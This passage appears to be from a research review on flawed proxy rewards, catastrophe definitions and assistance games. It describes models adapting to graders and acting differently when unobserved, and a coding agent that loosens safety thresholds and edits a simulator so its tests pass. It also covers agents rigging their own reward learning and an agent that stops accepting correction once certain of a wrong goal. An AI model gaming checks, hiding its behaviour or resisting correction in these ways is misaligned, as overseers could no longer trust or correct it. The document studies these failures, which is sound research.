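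Improved test scores are less convincing because reward-seeking could explain them. A model that has learned what graders look for could do well on alignment tests, including ones on unfamiliar subjects. Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training might teach such a model which behaviour earns reward in each setting without changing what it does when it doesn't expect to be graded.

### Results that would favour each interpretation

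Current evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that proxy failures are mostly random noise. There is much weaker evidence on how often models deliberately adapt to their graders and whether developers can train this behaviour out of them. Larger versions of the existing experiments could help answer both questions.

| Experiment | Result that suggests a learned strategy | Result that suggests fixable flaws |
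|---|---|---|
| Repeat the o3 study on several companies' full training runs, including safety training | Models side with the grader more as reinforcement learning increases | No consistent rise, or safety training removes it |
| Give models documents saying that nobody will grade their work | Honesty and effort decline | Behaviour hardly changes |
| Repair a known flaw in the reward | Models exploit other flaws instead | Total hacking falls and stays low |
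| Have experts investigate a random sample of agents' real work | Many serious or hidden shortcuts that users never reported | Mostly the minor, visible problems found in public reports |

Null results from small models would be weak evidence about larger ones, since some agents in Pan and colleagues' simulations changed strategy abruptly at a certain size. More capable models might also notice that their beliefs came from invented documents and hide their usual behaviour. The first two experiments would then miss the problem.

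In the repair experiment, researchers should test the model with a new grader before the model has earned any reward from that grader. Otherwise, even a model with no concept of a grader could stumble on a second flaw after the first repair, and training would then reinforce the new exploit. In the early test, a model that has only learned habits would behave as before, while a reward-seeking model that had read about what the new grader rewards would change its behaviour on the first task.

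## When a failed proxy amounts to a catastrophe

Flattery, padded medical advice and rewritten tests are failures of a proxy, but few people would call them catastrophes. A system trained on a flawed proxy may help people less than it could have, leave them worse off than if nobody had deployed it, or destroy much of what they value. Many theoretical results measure only how far a system falls short of the best possible performance, so they don't distinguish between these outcomes.

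### Baseline value and orthogonal value

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, measure harm on a scale between two reference points. *Baseline value* is what people would have if nobody deployed the agent, including any progress they would make on their own. An agent that achieves less than this has done harm, but so has a robot that knocks over a vase. To show how serious the harm is, the scale needs a lower point. This is *orthogonal value*, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

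V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

An agent that does 0.9-catastrophic harm has therefore wiped out at least 90% of the difference between the two.

The main example is Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. A person spends a long time building a city, then brings in an AI agent to help. The game world has a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 types of block. Orthogonal value comes from the simplest random course of events that is independent of the person's preferences, where "simplest" means describable by the shortest computer program. One very short program fills every cell at random, and another leaves the world as empty air. Neither world contains the city, because a program that produced buildings and parks would have to specify them, making it much longer.

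Losing the city would be a catastrophe for the person who built it, but not the worst possible result. If that person has a phobia of spiders, a city of giant spiders would be worse, but random blocks almost never form one. Marklund and colleagues therefore reject the worst case as a reference point, since only a malicious agent would aim for it. The usual worry about AI is closer to unintended harm, like the harm people do to animals when they clear a rainforest.

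They also calculate both values for a simple simulation on a 48-by-48 grid, in which the world gradually moves towards a place people like. The orthogonal value is 0. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state the world is already in and 3.7 from the improvements people would go on to make.

| Agent's performance | Share of the gap lost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | None | Beneficial, even if a better agent could have scored more |
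| 7.5 | 4% | Harmful, but minor |
| 4.1 | 47% | As bad as freezing the world in its current state |
| 0.8 | 90% | Most of the benefits of human activity are gone |

The definition does not specify what share must be lost for harm to count as a catastrophe. An agent that froze the world would destroy nothing that exists, yet would lose almost half the gap. The scale also applies to average performance, which can hide rare disasters. An agent with a 99% chance of scoring 8 and a 1% chance of scoring 0 averages 7.92, so it counts as beneficial.

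By this standard, the technical result called catastrophic Goodhart need not be a catastrophe, or even harmful, because it leaves true value no higher than the reference policy's, and that value could be above the baseline.

### Why competence can be more dangerous than random behaviour

In March 2026, the same three researchers published a theory of when pursuing a proxy leads to catastrophe. In their model, a designer gives an agent a fixed proxy reward before it starts work. The proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning that it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. An outcome is an entire course of events. The agent knows exactly how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest average proxy reward.

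Random behaviour can be safe in such a world even if nearly all outcomes are terrible. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans and 100 outcomes, only one of which is safe. Things are already arranged well and most plans change little, so 901 plans lead to the safe outcome. The other 99 each lead to a different harmful one. An agent that picks a plan at random is safe about 90% of the time.

A competent agent chooses among outcomes instead. If its goal is unrelated to what people want, each of the 100 outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. It then finds the plan that leads there, so it is safe only 1% of the time. A less competent agent that found the plan for its favourite outcome one time in ten, and otherwise acted at random, would be safe 81% of the time.

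Minecraft is similar, since an agent that pressed buttons at random would hardly damage a city. But random control of a chemical plant could be disastrous, and Marklund and colleagues accept that random actions can do great harm in some settings.

The March paper's more realistic example is a coding agent that tries to reduce the number of power outages. Some outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent reduces the count by loosening the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so its code still passes the tests, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

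The researchers acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually correct a flaw once they find it. The designers of this agent, for example, could forbid it to change the thresholds. But a capable agent can fail in too many other ways for anyone to list them all in advance.

### How much information a safe proxy must carry

The March paper's first theorem gives a lower limit on how much a proxy must reveal about people's preferences to be safe. Write s for the lowest average value that counts as safe, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. Write u for the average value that a fully competent agent would achieve with a goal unrelated to people's preferences, plus half the standard deviation of that value. The limit is

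information in bits ≥ D / A

D = s · log₂(s/u) + (1 − s) · log₂((1 − s)/(1 − u))

A is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knew the environment could bring it about, averaged over all the environments the designer thinks possible.

With s = 0.5 and u = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits.

| Attainability | Least information a safe proxy can carry |
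|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | 2.3 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 0.3 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.3 terabytes |

Dividing by attainability reflects the designer's need to plan for every set of outcomes the agent might be able to reach. In a simplified case, the outcomes fall into a million groups and the agent can reach only one, but the designer does not know which. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. If only 1% of outcomes are safe, giving the top-scoring outcome in one group a 50% chance of being safe takes at least 2.3 bits. The designer has to do this for every group, which takes at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes.

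Attainability matters far more than how bad an unrelated goal would be. Reducing u by a factor of 10,000, from 0.01 to one in a million, raises D less than fourfold, whereas reducing attainability by the same factor raises the limit 10,000-fold.

A comparison between two answers gives at most one bit about a labeller's preferences. The 300,000 comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' largest experiment therefore provide at most 300,000 bits, too few if attainability is one in a million. But a reward model usually starts from a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which also contains information about what people want. Nobody knows how many bits of that information end up in the reward. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a proxy with enough information could still be unsafe.

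The value u in this calculation comes from an early definition of catastrophe, in which Marklund and colleagues used the performance of a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal as the reference point. They now call this problematic because it depends on what such an agent would actually achieve. Orthogonal value avoids the problem by leaving the agent out of the definition.

### What decides attainability

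Attainability depends on how finely we describe outcomes and how much the designer does not know. For the coding agent, an outcome includes every future user request, every test log and all the data the code receives. Describing one such outcome might take terabytes, and the chance that the agent could bring about that exact outcome is tiny. The March paper suggests that the designer might need to list millions or billions of alternatives.

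Describing outcomes in fine detail can also raise the limit for no good reason. If each outcome includes the results of 20 coin tosses that the agent cannot influence, every outcome has at most about a one-in-a-million chance. By the formula, a safe proxy would then need more than 2.4 million bits, even if nobody cares how the coins land.

The formula gives this answer because the theorem assumes that each outcome's true reward is independent of every other's. Under that assumption, learning that one outcome is safe doesn't help to judge another that differs by a single coin toss. Real preferences are much more regular, in that nearly identical outcomes usually have similar value.

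The researchers deal with this by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The same limit then applies, with A as the attainability of a whole group. If all the coin results belong to one group, they no longer add to the information the designer must supply.

The researchers doubt that grouping outcomes helps much in practice, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If a safe way to run a power station needs a part that nobody makes, small variations on it probably need the same part. A group whose outcomes are all possible or all impossible together is no more attainable than any one of them.

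The minimum number of bits a safe proxy needs depends on how strongly the outcomes in a group are linked. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, and the agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of being able to reach each one. If it can reach either all of them or none, a safe proxy needs at least 2,300 bits. If the chances are independent, the agent can reach at least one outcome 63% of the time, and the minimum falls to 3.7 bits. The researchers do not measure which case is closer to the truth for a real system.

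People also generalise between groups. "Don't cut off a hospital's electricity" rules out harmful outcomes in power stations, software and city planning without anyone listing them. The paper leaves this kind of generalisation to future work, which is the most important gap in its argument. If a modest number of principles separates most safe outcomes from most unsafe ones, a safe proxy could be much smaller than the theorem implies.

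The theorem also assumes that knowing which outcomes are attainable reveals nothing about which ones people value. But people have spent centuries making the outcomes they like easier to reach, and Marklund and colleagues themselves treat the state of the world as evidence of what people want. However, an extremely capable agent could reach so many outcomes that this evidence would do little to narrow down which ones people value.

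### How closely real systems resemble the agent in the theorem

The agent in the theorem knows its environment and pursues one fixed objective optimally. Developers usually train current models with limited reinforcement learning, then freeze their parameters before release. The researchers point out that these models do not explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective when people use them, and that whether they might behave as if they did is an open question.

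The evidence is mixed on whether trained models pursue the objectives they were trained on. The o3 checkpoints that adapted to their graders' preferences behaved somewhat like agents pursuing reward, but the inconsistent errors that Hägele and colleagues measured look less like the steady pursuit of one goal. The March paper's claim that its results cover any objective from today's AI development pipelines is easy to misread as a claim about how trained models behave. Even if those objectives are all flawed in the required way, the models may not pursue them.

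Other theoretical results assume much less about the agent but also prove less. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether a catastrophic agent could ever pass a test of its values. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings, one of which makes two trains collide. The agent could agree with people about the other three settings and still rate the collision highest.

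A test that allows disagreement about even one setting in four cannot rule this agent out. With 20 switches, the test would have to rule out disagreement about every one of more than a million settings. When the possible states of the world form a continuous range, any test that allows some error, however small, will pass some catastrophic proxy. The proof constructs such a proxy by adding a very narrow spike to the true values at the worst state.

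An agent can cause damage even if its proxy includes everything people care about. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the damage comes from attributes that the proxy omits, but Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that include every attribute but weight them differently than people do. For example, a restaurant's AI manager might value both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

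These results prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. Cross and colleagues stress that they have not shown how likely training is to produce one, and that the proxy with a spike is not natural. They also define a full catastrophe as the worst possible outcome, the standard that Marklund and colleagues reject.

A much more natural error can also make an agent do harm. Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, describes what happens when a proxy rewards a step towards a goal as if it were part of the goal. Suppose an agent needs 100 attempts on average to reach a halfway stage, where it loses 1 point. It then moves on to the goal, where it gains 20 points, and returns to the start. Repeating this earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

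If the proxy instead gives the agent 1 point at the halfway point rather than taking one away, repeating the full cycle earns about 0.21 proxy points per step, but staying at the halfway point earns 1. The agent therefore stays there and loses 1 true point per step, when it would have lost none by doing nothing. In an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on human choices climbed a ladder that leads towards a key and then stayed at the top. People had preferred clips in which the agent was making progress, and the learned reward assigned value to that progress in itself.

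### Some limited optimisation helps

The March paper's third theorem, which it calls "Goldilocks' law", is more encouraging. However little information about people's preferences a proxy can carry, there is a way to construct a proxy within that limit, and a level of optimisation, that together do better on average than the best policy chosen without any such information. The theorem requires only that the policies that look equally good beforehand differ in their true value.

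To see why, reweight a set of plans by e^(λ × proxy score), as a KL penalty does with λ equal to 1/β. When λ is close to zero, each plan's probability changes at a rate of

probability × (plan's proxy score − average proxy score)

Multiplying by each plan's true value and adding up gives the rate at which average true value changes, which is the covariance between proxy score and true value. If better plans tend to score higher, this covariance is positive, so a small amount of optimisation helps at first, even if the proxy is badly wrong about a few plans. The proof uses a proxy that is a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. Its covariance with true value is positive on average, although a particular draw of the noise can make it negative.

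The theorem does not establish how large the benefit is or when it ends. Suppose one plan in a million is worth −100 but has a proxy score of 10. Half of the remaining plans are worth 0 and score 0, and the other half are worth 1 and score 1.

| λ | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.45 |
| 2 | −99 |

The best level of optimisation is close to the level at which the benefit disappears, and not far from the level at which disaster occurs. If the harmful plan's proxy score were 20 instead, a λ of 0.6 would already bring the average down to −9.8.

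The theorem therefore supports early stopping and regularisation in principle, since both limit how far an agent optimises. It also weakens the claim that a flawed proxy must be useless or dangerous. But it does not help developers find the right limit, and it guarantees a benefit only on average for some way of constructing a proxy, not for the particular proxy they have. Limiting optimisation also limits how much good a system can do, so the researchers look for an alternative.

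### Learning preferences while the agent works

The alternative is to keep updating the proxy. A designer could watch the agent and correct it, or the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn what people want from its surroundings. In Van Roy's version of the Midas story, the genie who grants the wish could have prevented the disaster by asking, "are you really sure? even food?"

Continuous learning could greatly reduce the information needed in advance. In the example with a million groups of outcomes, the designer had to prepare for every group because nobody knew which one the agent could reach. If the agent first finds out which group it can reach and then asks about that group, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. The March theorem covers only objectives fixed in advance, so it does not apply to such an agent. The researchers have not proved that continuous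 learning prevents catastrophe and list this as a question for future work.

Assistance games, the framework Russell favours, are the best-developed version of the idea. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system called AssistanceZero that helps people in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. That number makes the problem look harder than it is, since identifying one of 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely goals takes only about 1,300 bits of information. Building what a player has in mind is also a much narrower task than working out everything people care about.

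An agent also has to recognise when it should ask. Suppose a question takes time worth 0.01 points to a person, and a plan would lose 1,000 points if it failed. An agent that puts the chance of failure at one in a million expects to lose 0.001 points, so it goes ahead without asking. If the true chance is one in ten, the expected loss is 100 points. The genie would ask about food only if it suspected that Midas might want to eat. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the usual assumption in assistance games that the person and the robot both know the initial probabilities of the possible goals. A real designer would have to supply those probabilities, and they could be wrong.

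Van Roy expects that comparing long sequences of actions in complex environments will take too much human effort. AI models could help by making each comparison and giving a short reason for a person to approve or reject, or by debating which sequence is better. The person would have less to read but would depend more on what the AI models mentioned.

### An agent that steers what it learns

A more fundamental objection is that an agent can influence the answers it learns from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward and optimise it at the same time. Its example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Being a banker earns 10 points under the banker's goal, while being a doctor earns 1 under the doctor's goal. If the child knows that the mother will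 recommend banking and the father medicine, the child can secure the easier goal by asking the mother, and so chooses a goal rather than learning one.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable* because the agent's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. A riggable process can make an agent do things that are bad by every goal it is considering. Suppose the agent loses 2 points for asking the mother.

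| | Value under the banker's goal | Value under the doctor's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 8 | −1 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under either goal, but the child asks the mother because that leads to the banker's goal and a score of 8. Asking the father leads to the doctor's goal and a score of 1.

Preventing this kind of bias is not enough. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Its goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is not riggable. The agent reverses the rule anyway, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

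The safest learning processes are *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. For example, if both parents are certain to give the same advice, asking either one reveals the advice without affecting it. Armstrong and colleagues give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable and illustrate it in simple simulations.

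However, there may be no fixed fact about human preferences to discover. People's preferences change, and an AI system they use every day may help change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of serving a person whose preferences change. Each either allows influence the person would not want or makes the system too cautious. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that an assistance game still assumes people have a utility function to learn, even if the agent is unsure which one is correct.

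An agent may also become less willing to accept correction. According to *The Oversight Game*, an agent in an assistance game lets people intervene only while it is uncertain about its goal, so if it becomes certain of a wrong goal, it no longer has a reason to let them.

### What the formal guarantees cover

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with proven guarantees for repeated assistance games. In each round, a person has a preference that the assistant cannot see. The person acts, the assistant responds, and both receive the same reward. With these methods, their average reward over many rounds approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a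 widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

Learning may be slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guaranteed bound on the shortfall per round shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree on a code in advance, four times as many rounds are enough.

The guarantee holds only if the sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences may respond to earlier rounds, as they would if the assistant influenced them. The assistant also sees the true reward after every round. Developers who rely on a proxy cannot measure that reward, so the method does not solve the problem of a flawed grader.

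An assistant with a 63% guarantee can still do harm. If the best strategies would earn 1 point per round and people would earn 0.8 without the assistant, it could lower their average to 0.63 and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also covers the total over many rounds, so the assistant can meet it despite a single disastrous round. The assistant can learn from such a round and do better if the game continues, but it may not get another chance after a disaster at a power station or in a city.
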